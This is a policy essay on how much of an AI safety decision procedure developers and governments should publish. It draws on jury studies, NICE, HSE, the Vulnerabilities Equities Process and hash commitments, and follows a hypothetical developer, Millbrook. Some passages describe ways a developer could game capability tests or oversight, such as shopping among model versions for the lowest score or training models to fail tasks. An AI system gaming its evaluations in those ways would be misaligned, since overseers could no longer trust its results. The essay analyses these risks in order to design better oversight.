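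### Companies and officials who showed their sums

The economist W. Kip Viscusi studies what happens to companies that put a value on lives. The standard method derives that value from small risks. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year for $500, 10,000 workers together receive $5 million for one expected death. Economists call that $5 million the value of a statistical life.

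In Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), almost 500 people eligible for jury service judged a company after a car accident. Versions of the case differed in whether and how the company had analysed the risk beforehand. People awarded punitive damages, which come on top of compensation, more often against companies that had weighed cost against safety. Companies that put a higher value on life did even worse, because people used that value as a starting point for the penalty. A company that analysed risk the way a government agency would could therefore pay more in damages.

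Viscusi saw the same pattern in real trials. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over burns to passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had compared the cost of design changes with the cost of burn injuries. A judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old died when the rear door of a minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had decided against a new part that cost 50 cents a vehicle. An appeals court later threw out the punitive damages.

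The jury may have punished Chrysler for a bad decision rather than for the analysis behind it. At $5 million a life, a 50-cent part is worth fitting if it prevents one death per 10 million vans. Chrysler maintained that the defect posed no significant risk, and its case depended on that being true.

The experiment avoids this problem because it includes companies whose analysis was sound, but it has other limitations. Participants answered a survey and did not discuss the case with other jurors. In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, Vidmar accused the wider programme of jury experiments of error and overreaching. Exxon had helped fund that programme while fighting a large punitive award, and in 2008 the Supreme Court declined to rely on the research because of that funding. Professional decision makers may also react less strongly than jurors. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the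 Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, state judges were less inclined than jurors to expect zero risk.

Officials have also been criticised for using explicit numbers. In its analysis of the Clear Skies air pollution bill, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued the life of an American over 70 at $2.3 million and that of a younger one at $3.7 million, according to Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003). Campaigners called the difference the "senior death discount". Protesters in Los Angeles wore stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. In May 2003 the agency's head, Christie Whitman, announced that it would not use age-adjusted analysis in its decisions. She also said, according to Grist, "I'm not in the business of putting a price on life".

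Her agency continued to put a value on the lives that its rules would save. *Cheapening the Value Of Life*, by the environmental campaign group NRDC, claims that even the discount survived for a while. In an analysis of a rule on diesel engines, it moved to a section at the end of the document, where an older person's life counted for 65% of a younger person's.

The protesters had a reasonable case, and their success shows that publication can change a contested judgement. It also shows how narrow public attention can be. The agency had published two estimates of the bill's benefits, $93 billion without the discount and $11 billion with it. A 37% discount could not by itself have caused an 88% fall, so most of the gap must have come from other assumptions, which did not attract the same protest. The Bush administration was not alone in applying a discount for age. Canada used a value 25%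 lower for people over 65 in 2000, according to Resources' *Mortality Risk Valuation and Age*.

### Reasons to leave things unsaid

People who would rather not write the number down have reasons besides embarrassment. *Tragic Choices* (1978), by the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, examines how societies ration things that people die without. Most societies hold that life is beyond price but also refuse to spend without limit on saving it. An explicit rationing rule exposes this contradiction and damages a belief that makes people treat each other better. Societies therefore often use methods that obscure the choice, such as juries that give no reasons, and change methods when people see through them. Calabresi and Bobbitt recognized that this sacrifices honesty, which they also valued.

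In one of the best-known examples, a committee of ordinary citizens in Seattle chose in the early 1960s which patients would get one of the few kidney dialysis machines. In 1962 *Life* magazine described how the members had considered patients' jobs, families and churchgoing, and the committee became notorious. Ten years later Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it. The committee had no written criteria, but this informality did not protect it once a journalist had described its meetings.

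The argument applies better to governments than to companies. A health service has to turn some patients away this week, whatever it says about the value of life, whereas Millbrook can wait two months and release Tern with better security. If Millbrook won't wait because a rival is about to launch, most people would call that a taboo trade-off, and secrecy about it would protect the company more than public belief in the value of life.

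In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. One person may want to protect an endangered species out of duty to nature, and another because it might yield a medicine. They can pass a law together as long as nobody makes them settle their philosophical differences first. Leaving the principles unstated also shows respect to the losing side, because the law has not rejected their deepest beliefs.

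This argument supports leaving reasons unstated much more than it supports leaving rules unwritten. Millbrook's board could agree on a trigger of 20 tasks out of 40 even if one member thinks any added risk is wrong and another thinks the trigger is twice as strict as it should be. The board could publish that trigger without ever agreeing on a risk threshold. This may be partly why capability thresholds are popular.

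Compromise on particular cases is easier without a published rule. If two directors want to hold back the model Tern and two want to sell it, they can agree on a limited release to hospitals and decide about the next model later. Under a public rule, the same deal looks like a breach of the rule or a precedent for later cases, so each side has more reason to fight.

Lobbyists also know exactly what to try to change when a rule contains a written number. A new government can cancel the rule quickly, as President Trump did in January 2025 when he revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers training models above 10^26 operations to report to the government. The government's less formal, voluntary testing of new models continued under a new name. Informal arrangements can stop just as quickly, though, and fewer people may notice. The White House's informal requests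 to developers in June 2026 appeared without warning and could disappear the same way.

### Candour among experts

Informality may also help experts speak freely. The economist Andrea Prat showed in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) how openness can make them less useful. In his model, an expert wants to look competent. If outsiders see what the expert did but not how it turned out, the expert has a reason to ignore private information and do whatever a competent person would usually do.

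Some invented numbers show why. Ten in every hundred new models are dangerous. A good tester always recognises them. A poor one is right 70% of the time, so she gives a warning about 7 of the 10 dangerous models and 27 of the 90 safe ones. Half of all testers are good. If outsiders see only that a tester gave a warning, the probability that she is good is

10 / (10 + 34) = 23%.

The probability that a tester who stays quiet is good is 90 / (90 + 66), or 58%. A good tester who cares about her reputation will therefore hesitate to warn anyone, even though her warnings are always right. If outsiders later learn that the model was dangerous, the probability that a tester who gave a warning is good rises to 10 / (10 + 7), or 59%, so honesty doesn't hurt her reputation.

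Candour is harder in AI than in many other fields because when Millbrook holds a model back, nobody finds out what it would have done. The tester who stopped it may never be able to prove she was right. Publishing only her vote wouldn't help her, but publishing the results of later, more thorough tests would.

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat looked for these effects in the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. Its members had believed that staff erased the tapes of their meetings after writing the minutes. In October 1993 it came out that the Fed had kept transcripts, and the committee soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Hansen and his co-authors used software to sort the discussions by subject and compared newer members, who had more reputation to build, with experienced ones.

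After 1993, the newer members brought more data about the economy, which suggests that they prepared harder, but they took less part in the back and forth about interest rates. The researchers measured how far each member influenced what others talked about later, and concluded that the gain from better preparation outweighed the loss from conformity. Influence is an indirect measure of how good a discussion was, and the study can't show whether the committee set better interest rates. It is still the best evidence available on this point, and it comes from real experts making important decisions.

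Both the model and the study concern openness about what individuals say or do. An institution can publish its rules and decisions without revealing who argued or voted for what. Millbrook could print its trigger, Tern's score and the reasons for holding Tern back while keeping the meeting private, and the experiment on school rules suggests that closing the meeting would reduce acceptance only slightly. Worries about candour are therefore a reason to close meetings, or to wait a long time before publishing transcripts, but not to leave the procedure unwritten.

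### Two British bodies that published their limits

Britain has tested the fear that an explicit number is politically fatal. NICE, which advises the health service in England on new treatments, measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. For about two decades, NICE generally recommended treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. A drug that cost £60,000 and gave a patient two extra years in full health would have been at the upper limit.

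NICE's published cost-effectiveness threshold caused repeated political trouble. Newspapers ran stories about cancer patients whom NICE had refused a drug, and in 2009 NICE relaxed the threshold for end-of-life treatments. Ministers later set up the Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for drugs that NICE had turned down or not yet assessed. The fund spent more than £1 billion before the government reformed it in 2016 and gave NICE a central role in it. In December 2025, after years of complaints from drug companies, the British government agreed to raise the threshold to between £25,000 and £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year as part of a medicines deal with the United States.

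NICE's opponents won exceptions and eventually a higher threshold, much as defenders of informality would predict. But NICE survived, and anyone could see what the exceptions cost. Economists could also argue that the threshold was too high, which they could hardly have done if NICE had kept it secret. Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the health service's other spending produced a QALY for about every £13,000. If that is right, each drug approved at £30,000 per QALY caused other patients to lose more health than its recipients gained.

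The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, faced less controversy. It published limits on tolerable risk in 1988, on the recommendation of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, and later extended them to other industries. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE suggested a maximum risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It considers a risk below about 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE also proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year.

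If a thousand people near a chemical plant each faced a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, the expected number of deaths would be 0.1 a year, the same as under Millbrook's rule. HSE's version sounds much milder because it describes one person's risk and requires the operator to try to reduce it.

The most serious challenge came from the European Commission, which took Britain to court for letting employers consider cost at all, and lost in 2007. This challenge was the opposite of the one politicians fear. The case concerned the wording of the Health and Safety at Work Act, not the Health and Safety Executive's figures.

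NICE probably had more trouble because its refusals affect patients journalists can interview, while HSE's limits concern people nobody can name in advance. HSE's limits also don't obviously save the government money. A developer's risk threshold would have no identifiable victims, like HSE's limits, but it would have a visible financial motive, like NICE's refusals.

Explicit limits have survived in two British cases, but that doesn't prove they are politically safe everywhere. In the United States, back surgeons who disliked a federal agency's treatment guideline helped persuade Congress to cut the agency's budget in the mid-1990s, and the agency stopped writing guidelines. In 2010 Congress barred a new research institute from using a cost per QALY as a threshold. Most frontier AI developers are American, so these cases are at least as relevant as NICE.

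### What an unwritten limit costs

An official who won't state a value for a life still implies one each time she approves or rejects a safety measure, and that value can vary enormously between decisions. Viscusi reports that the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites cost at least $6 billion for each case of cancer it prevented, 1,200 times the $5 million he uses as the value of a life. He blames laws that often forbid agencies to weigh costs against benefits.

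Leaving the value of life unstated can also lead to too little protection. In the early 1980s the White House budget office blocked a rule on warning workers about hazardous chemicals. The safety agency had valued each death at only the medical costs and lost earnings. Viscusi recalculated the benefits using the value of a statistical life, which made them ten times larger, and the government issued the rule the day after his report reached the White House. This is his own account of his success, but the tenfold increase explains why American agencies have since adopted the method.

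When no one is allowed to state a limit, people can't tell when they have done enough. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe this problem in European medical device regulation, where the Commission had ruled out economic considerations. Certification bodies complained that they didn't know when manufacturers should stop reducing risk, and they came to accept proof that a manufacturer's safety measures were state of the art. Google's fallback of matching other companies' security is similar. If every company uses the others as its standard, nobody has decided whether that standard is high enough.

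An unwritten limit is also easy to move. A chief executive who has already paid for Tern will find reasons why its risk is tolerable, and no earlier statement contradicts him. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think setting a limit in advance prevents this motivated reasoning. They concede that it shifts the temptation to skewing the risk estimate, much as Anthropic's pause pledge put pressure on its tests. They suggest splitting the estimate among assessors who each judge only one step of an attack, so that no one can easily aim for a particular total.

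Staff turnover makes the problem worse. Suppose Millbrook's safety officer delayed three models because they gave unusually good advice on growing bacteria. If she leaves without writing that down, her successor will know about the delays but not the reason for them. OpenAI appoints members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, so unwritten precedents there could be lost quickly.

By 2014 General Motors had recalled 29 million vehicles for faulty ignition switches and other defects, and had documented thirteen deaths from the switches. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, found no mention of any safety study in the 315-page report that the company commissioned on the failure. Officials had instructions to avoid words such as "defect". In meetings they gave the "GM nod", agreeing that someone should act while knowing that nobody would. Viscusi believes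 that the company stopped analysing safety openly because juries had punished it for doing so. He offers little direct evidence for that link, and a company can neglect safety for many other reasons. If he is right, political and legal risk led the company to handle safety informally, which helped the defect last for years.

Documents that a company never meant the public to read can do more damage than published ones. In the 1970s Ford estimated that a change to prevent fires in cars that rolled over would cost $11 a vehicle, a total of about $137 million, and would save 180 lives. It valued each life at $200,000, a government figure, and put the total benefit at about $50 million. When a magazine printed the memo in 1977, readers took it as proof that Ford had knowingly let people burn in its Pintos. MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* also presents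 the $11 estimate as part of a decision about the Pinto. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that Ford had written the memo for the federal regulator and that it covered rollovers in all American cars. The Pinto's notorious fires came from rear-end crashes.

Ford might have avoided some of this by publishing the analysis itself and explaining where the figure came from. It would also have learned sooner that the figure was far too low. Valuing each life at $1 million would have justified the change.

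### Numerical limits for AI

No frontier developer or government appears to have published a numerical risk threshold for AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* found in 2024 that companies had no clear limits of this kind. The frameworks published since then usually state only the size of the harm. OpenAI's legal framework, for example, gives a number of deaths and a cost but no probability. xAI has published other numbers, such as a goal that its models answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the forbidden questions in a test. Converting that score into a probability of disaster would require further assumptions.

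Other industries publish numerical limits on risk. The US limit for catastrophic aircraft failures is one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers lack the records needed to support such a figure. The Frontier Model Forum says that their risk estimates are mostly qualitative and that the numerical ones are often based on expert opinion.

Millbrook runs into this difficulty when it tries to derive a trigger for Tern from its limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose 20 people a year would try to use Tern to make a biological weapon, and 5% of them, or one person a year, would get past its filter. To stay within the limit, Tern can raise that person's chance of killing 1,000 people by at most 1 in 10,000. Biologists would then have to say which score on the forty tasks corresponds to that increase.

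All three inputs are guesses. If each could be three times too low, the true risk could be 27 times the estimate. Millbrook might calculate a comfortable 1 in 20,000 when the real risk was about 1 in 740. Publishing that estimate would cause Millbrook as much political trouble as an explicit limit would, but it would constrain Millbrook's decisions much less.

For this reason, Koessler and her co-authors want companies to base most decisions on capability thresholds, and to use risk thresholds to help set them. They would give risk thresholds more weight as risk estimates improve. Even a rough number has some use today, because it can reveal, for example, that a company unintentionally tolerates a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

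A stated limit on total risk also makes gradual increases visible. Many developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds to what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep", in which many small additions become a large total. If ten models each add a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, the total is 1 in 2,000. That is five times Millbrook's limit, even though every model passed. Without a stated limit, there is no figure to compare the total with.

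Somebody would have to choose the risk limit, and experts on risk disagree widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the survey of other industries lists a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels. That is 100,000 times stricter than the British limit for transporting dangerous substances. Facts about accidents can't settle this difference, because the choice depends on how much the benefits matter and how cautious people want to be.

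Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung conclude that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, largely agrees. It says companies can be open about their thresholds, but the final judgement needs public discussion and suitable institutions. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that companies have taken over the decision because governments have not made it. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. He thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that society decides how much to accept.

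Psychology is another reason for a regulator, rather than a developer, to publish the limit. When Millbrook publishes a limit, it appears to be trading strangers' lives for its own revenue. A regulator earns nothing from the model, so it can more credibly describe the same limit as a choice between the people AI might harm and the people it might help. Like HSE, it can also set a ceiling well before any particular product depends on it.

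Politicians would still have to defend a regulator's numerical limit at every election. In the United States, a limit could provoke a backlash like the one against the 1994 federal guidelines on back pain, when spine surgeons lobbied Congress to defund the agency that issued them. Politicians can avoid that fight by leaving the limit unstated, but developers then continue to set it themselves with each release.

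## Publishing part of a procedure

Most objections to publishing a safety decision procedure apply to only a few of its parts. Publishing a list of forty tasks makes cheating easier, and publishing a limit on deaths attracts bad press, but neither is a reason to hide how long a review takes. A developer or government can publish some parts and show the rest to a smaller audience. This often fails because that audience depends on the developer or government it is checking, or never tells anyone what it found.

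### Public rules and private tests

Millbrook could publish its trigger of 20 tasks out of 40, the kinds of task in the test, and Tern's score. It could show the tasks themselves only to the biologists who wrote them and to outside testers. Readers could then check that a score of 22 led to a delay, but rivals couldn't train their models to fail the tasks. Leitner and Williams's argument for secret bank tests fits this arrangement, because the regulator in their model announces its pass mark.

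However, readers can't tell how hard the tasks are. If Millbrook swapped ten of them for tasks that no model can do, Tern's score would fall to about 17 without any change to the published rule. Millbrook could help readers by publishing comparison scores. If biology students average 9 on the test and specialists average 30, a reader knows roughly what 22 means, and she would notice if the specialists averaged 21 the next year. Millbrook could also publish retired tasks, except for those that contain dangerous information.

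### Redactions that someone else checks

A company that redacts a passage usually decides for itself whether the passage was sensitive, but Anthropic has started to involve other readers. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses whether its Claude Mythos Preview model might cause serious harm by acting on its own. The public version leaves out text that could help people misuse the model, and commercially sensitive text that would be of too little benefit to the public. Anthropic's technical staff, including an internal Stress-Testing Team, can read the full version, and the company promised to show it to some outside reviewers. Anthropic asks all the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

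This is better than a company checking its own redactions, but the reviewers can only comment. If Anthropic kept their comments private, the public would learn nothing from the review. A reviewer would be a much stronger check if she could announce, without permission, that she had read the full text and disagreed with, say, four of the cuts.

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would also require companies to identify and justify any "redactions or omissions" in the information they have to publish. Covering omissions might partly address the gap in California's law, which requires an explanation only for redactions. But the proposal describes the required information broadly, for example as how a company plans to assess catastrophic risks, so a company could argue that a missing pass mark isn't an omission.

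### Filing now and publishing later

Some facts, such as the delay to Millbrook's security work, are dangerous only for a while. Millbrook could tell a regulator about the delay in March and the public in June, once the work is finished.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest sharing different information with different recipients. Details of current and planned training runs would go only to governments. Test results, safeguards, and reports of accidents and near misses would go to governments, independent experts, and other developers that file their own reports. They concede that the categories overlap, because a technique for controlling a model may also make it more capable.

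Their list of recipients doesn't include the public, so a rule for later publication would have to be added. The rule should depend on something the company doesn't control. Millbrook could promise, for example, to publish when the security work is finished or after six months, whichever comes first. A promise to publish "when it is safe" would let it wait forever.

Late publication can show whether a company decided honestly, but it can't stop a bad release. Millbrook may already be selling Tern's successor by the time readers see the evidence on Tern.

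### Outsiders inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

The White House accord of 29 September relies on auditors instead. It is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The auditors must assess whether a company's internal controls and detection systems work properly, and a committee of the company's board then reviews their reports and enforces any repairs, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company could pass such an audit with weak controls that work as designed. Because the reports go to the company's board, the public may never see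 them.

Embedded evaluators can see more than visiting auditors. Suppose Millbrook makes 20 safety decisions in a year and breaks its rules in two of them. An auditor who checks five decisions at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one breach. An evaluator who works at Millbrook every day could see all 20. She might also notice things that never became formal decisions, such as a plan to test five versions of Tern and release the one with the lowest score.

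But she also has lunch with the engineers, and her employer wants Millbrook to renew its contract. If she has only a 50% chance of reporting any given breach, outsiders have a 75% chance of hearing about at least one. If she needs Millbrook's permission to publish anything, that chance could be close to zero.

Her right to report therefore matters more than having a desk at Millbrook. At a minimum, she should be able to say publicly what she was allowed to see, what Millbrook refused to show her and whether its decisions followed its rules. Millbrook could ask her to delay publishing the details of a security flaw, but not her conclusion about whether it followed its rules.

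### Fixing a private text with a hash

Zhu could study silent changes because the frameworks he compared were public. A company can rewrite a private document without outsiders noticing. If it publishes a cryptographic hash of the document, it can keep the text private for now and still let outsiders check later whether it was changed.

A hash function is a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of letters and digits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find two files that give the same string. Millbrook could use one as follows:

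1. It writes down the private part of its procedure and adds a long random number at the end.
2. It runs the file through the hash function and publishes the resulting string with the date.
3. It keeps the file, including the random number, and changes nothing in it.
4. Later, it gives the file to an auditor or publishes it.
5. The reader runs the file through the same function. If the result matches the published string, Millbrook hasn't changed the file.

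The random number prevents readers from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only the sentence "The trigger is 20 tasks out of 40", a reader could replace the 20 with every number from 0 to 40, hash each version, and see which one matched the published hash.

Anthropic has used this method for software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) could describe few of the flaws the model had found, because more than 99% of them were still unfixed. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published hashes of documents about undisclosed flaws and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

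One of those strings has 56 characters. To cheat, Anthropic would have needed two different documents with the same string. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 5 × 10^33 attempts, or more than 160 million years at a billion billion attempts a second. Cheating would be easier if somebody found a weakness in the hash function. Anthropic used SHA-3, a recent design. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* mentions attacks by Anthropic's model on several other designs, including the older hash function SHA-1. Companies should therefore choose a current function and publish a new hash if researchers begin to find problems with it.

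Millbrook could cheat more easily by writing three procedures with triggers of 18, 20 and 24, publishing a hash of each under an uninformative label, and later revealing only the one that suits it. Readers should insist on one hash for each named document and a date by which Millbrook must reveal all the documents. Even then, a matching hash shows only that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published, so an auditor still has to check whether Millbrook followed the procedure.

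The White House could publish a hash of its review framework without revealing the text. If it later released the text, readers could confirm that officials hadn't rewritten it after a controversial decision.

### A published charter with secret inputs

The American government already runs a secret review under published rules. When one of its agencies discovers an unknown flaw in a piece of software, it can tell the maker, who will probably fix it, or keep the flaw and use it to break into computers. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process decides which. ("Equities" are the competing interests of the agencies involved.)

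The government created the process in 2010 and kept its existence classified until 2014, when Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had secretly exploited a serious flaw called Heartbleed. Intelligence officials denied this and revealed the process in their defence. They didn't mention that agencies had failed to follow it between 2010 and 2013. Michael Daniel, a former adviser to President Obama, said that in those years only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it held, and not in the way the rules required, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The public couldn't object because it didn't know the procedure existed.

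A lawsuit made the original charter public in 2016, and the government published a new one in November 2017. Under the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), agencies disclose flaws unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using them.

Zero Day describes a process in which the agency that finds a flaw recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. A secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, which then have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If the agencies can't agree, they vote. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to do so. If they keep it secret, they review the decision every year.

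The flaws, the arguments and the votes stay secret. A review by the Council on Foreign Relations gave the charter a passing grade for defining the process clearly and requiring the yearly reassessment. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, calling the release "a huge positive step forward". An enemy who reads the charter learns how long the agencies have to reply to each other but nothing about any flaw. The charter is therefore a precedent for publishing the steps of the AI review.

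Critics worried that agencies can keep a flaw out of the process because of agreements with partners. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that non-disclosure agreements are reportedly very common in this trade. The Council's reviewer gave the charter a failing mark on this point because the details are classified. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, told TechTarget that the critics might be misreading the clause about these agreements. Outsiders couldn't settle the disagreement because they didn't know the terms of the agreements or how many flaws they covered.

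Outsiders also could not check whether agencies followed the charter. In it, the government promised an annual report with an unclassified summary, but the public had not seen one after three years, according to *Assessing the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, Three Years After the VEP Charter* (Thompson, 2021). The administration had also abolished the post of the official responsible for the process. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, learned that FBI investigators had exploited a Firefox flaw that nobody had reported to the company. Agencies should have reviewed that flaw under the charter, but Mozilla had no way to find out whether they did.

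Thompson thinks publishing the charter may even have done some harm, because it partly placated campaigners who had been pressing Congress to put the process into law. The AI coalition that wants the White House to release its framework could run into the same problem if it succeeds.

### Statistics without a denominator

Congress required the annual report by law, with an unclassified appendix for the public. The first appendix to become public, which Senator Ron Wyden published as the Biden administration was ending, is one page long and covers fiscal year 2023. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosed flaws, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws from earlier years that agencies had reconsidered. The office couldn't say how many had been fixed, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that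 information.

The appendix doesn't say how many flaws the agencies kept. In 2017, Rob Joyce, who ran the process at the White House, said the government disclosed about 90% of the flaws it obtained, according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). The published figures for 2023 would fit that rate if agencies reviewed about 32 new submissions and kept three, but they would also fit a rate of 50% if agencies reviewed 58 and kept 29. The ten reconsidered flaws suggest that agencies had built up at least a modest stock, since accumulating ten at three a year would take more than three years.

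Useful statistics would include the number of flaws reviewed, kept secret and excluded from review. Wyden's office also wants to know how often the agencies that use flaws outvote the agencies that defend against them, and how many decisions follow an appeal. None of these counts would identify a flaw, although other governments might learn something about American capabilities from a large total.

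The equivalent for the review of frontier models would be the number of models developers submitted, the number the NSA designated, and the length and outcome of each review. Without the outcomes, a total of five completed reviews could mean five clean results or five models with serious problems that companies released anyway.

### Published limits and classified methods

De Mooy cites export controls as another precedent. For decades, the United States has published technical limits for sensitive products, such as encryption key length or computing hardware performance, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A manufacturer can work out its obligations by measuring its product against the published limit.

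Manufacturers can also design a product to fall just below the limit. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then sold a Chinese version, the A800, that transferred data at 400. A year later the department rewrote the rule. A secret limit would have prevented this, but Nvidia wouldn't have known which chips it could legally sell. The department had also chosen a feature that Nvidia could reduce while keeping much of the chip's value.

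The comparison with AI is imperfect because a company can read an encryption key's length from the design but has to test a model to find out how well it can hack. De Mooy suggests a public screen, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers know whether to expect a review, with the classified tests coming afterwards. She does not think computing power defines risk, because a developer can stay under the limit and add dangerous abilities later with cheap extra training. Officials would therefore also need to look at some models just below the limit.

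### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably review models before release. She would judge its framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it:

1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
3. Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
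4. What can a developer do if it thinks a determination is wrong?
5. What will the government tell the public, and when?

Officials could answer the last four almost completely without describing a test, and they could answer much of the first.

For the time limit, she wants a maximum period, release by default when it ends, and a fixed list of possible outcomes. These run from permission to proceed to a restriction under a named law, each with written reasons. Release by default would mostly make the present position explicit, because the executive order gives testers no power to stop a release, even if they find something alarming on day 29. If officials wanted to restrict the model for longer, they would have to say which law allowed it.

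About 100 organisations had early access when she wrote in August. Publishing the criteria would show a bank or hospital how to qualify without revealing what the NSA tests. Officials could still keep the names of the chosen organisations private while those organisations repair their systems.

The rules for an appeal are equally safe to publish. Explaining a particular determination is harder, because telling Millbrook exactly why Tern was covered might reveal which hacking tasks the NSA uses. De Mooy allows narrow redactions for national security and wants a different government authority to hear the appeal. That authority could read the full explanation even if Millbrook received a redacted one.

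She asks for annual public figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. She also wants prompt notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. Because there are so few frontier developers, reporting that one model was restricted might reveal which one. In a case like Fable 5, customers would already know because the model would have stopped working.

Her proposals also address reports that never appear. If the reviewers failed to produce a report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process has produced only one public appendix, and might have produced more under such a rule.

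What makes a model covered is the hardest question to answer openly. She wants a developer to be able to predict the answer before it finishes training. Officials could publish the relevant kinds of ability, the standard of evidence and the steps the NSA director follows. For example, they could say that a model is likely to be covered if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human guidance, which is similar to OpenAI's public definition of Critical. They would have to withhold the tasks, and perhaps the exact threshold if it described those tasks, so developers with borderline models would still be unsure.

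### Outside assessors and published partner criteria

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. If the standard contains a mistake, nobody outside has the information and expertise to catch it. The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, as third-party assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

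These centres already have secure buildings and work with the agencies involved, so they could examine the classified benchmark without making it public. They also don't depend on money from AI developers. But the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose them, so they would be more independent of Anthropic and OpenAI than of the agency whose work they were checking. Letting them send their disagreements to Congress, even in a classified letter, would help.

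The Federation also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Publishing these criteria would reveal nothing about the tests, and it would answer part of De Mooy's third question. NIST already has a role in the review. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, lists NIST in its summary of the order as one of the bodies that officials consult about the benchmark.

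### What each part needs

The Federation's assessors could check the benchmark, but the criteria should be public because a hospital needs to read them to find out whether it qualifies. The right audience for each part of the procedure depends on who has to use it.

| Component | Strongest reason to publish | Strongest reason to withhold | Narrowest audience that could still check it |
|---|---|---|---|
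| List of harms | Outsiders can notice a missing danger | Gaps show attackers what nobody is testing for | Independent experts in each field |
| Capability threshold | Readers can predict decisions and compare them with the rule | Developers can stop just below it | An auditor with the test results |
| Risk threshold | The people who bear the risk can object to it | A hostile quotation may make officials abandon it | A regulator that answers to elected politicians |
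| Test tasks and scoring | Experts can judge whether the test measures the danger | Developers can train models to pass, and some tasks are dangerous in themselves | A few specialists with security clearance and no stake in the model |
| Test results | Careful developers can prove that they followed their rules | A high score shows thieves which model to steal | An evaluator who can rerun the test |
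| Safeguards | Outside experts can find weaknesses before attackers do | Details of a filter help people get round it | Hired security testers who can report to a regulator |
| Who decides, and how to appeal | Readers can see conflicts of interest, and developers can challenge mistakes | Named officials may face lobbying or threats | An inspector general or independent board committee |
| Reasons for a decision | People can accept or contest it on its merits | They may reveal an unfixed flaw or a commercial plan | An appeal body that sees the full reasons |
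| Changes and exceptions | Outsiders can tell a correction from a retreat | Honest corrections may attract unfair criticism | An auditor with both versions and their published hashes |
| Early-access partners | Rivals can see whether the selection was fair | Attackers may strike before a partner has repaired its systems | A congressional committee that sees the names, with the criteria public |
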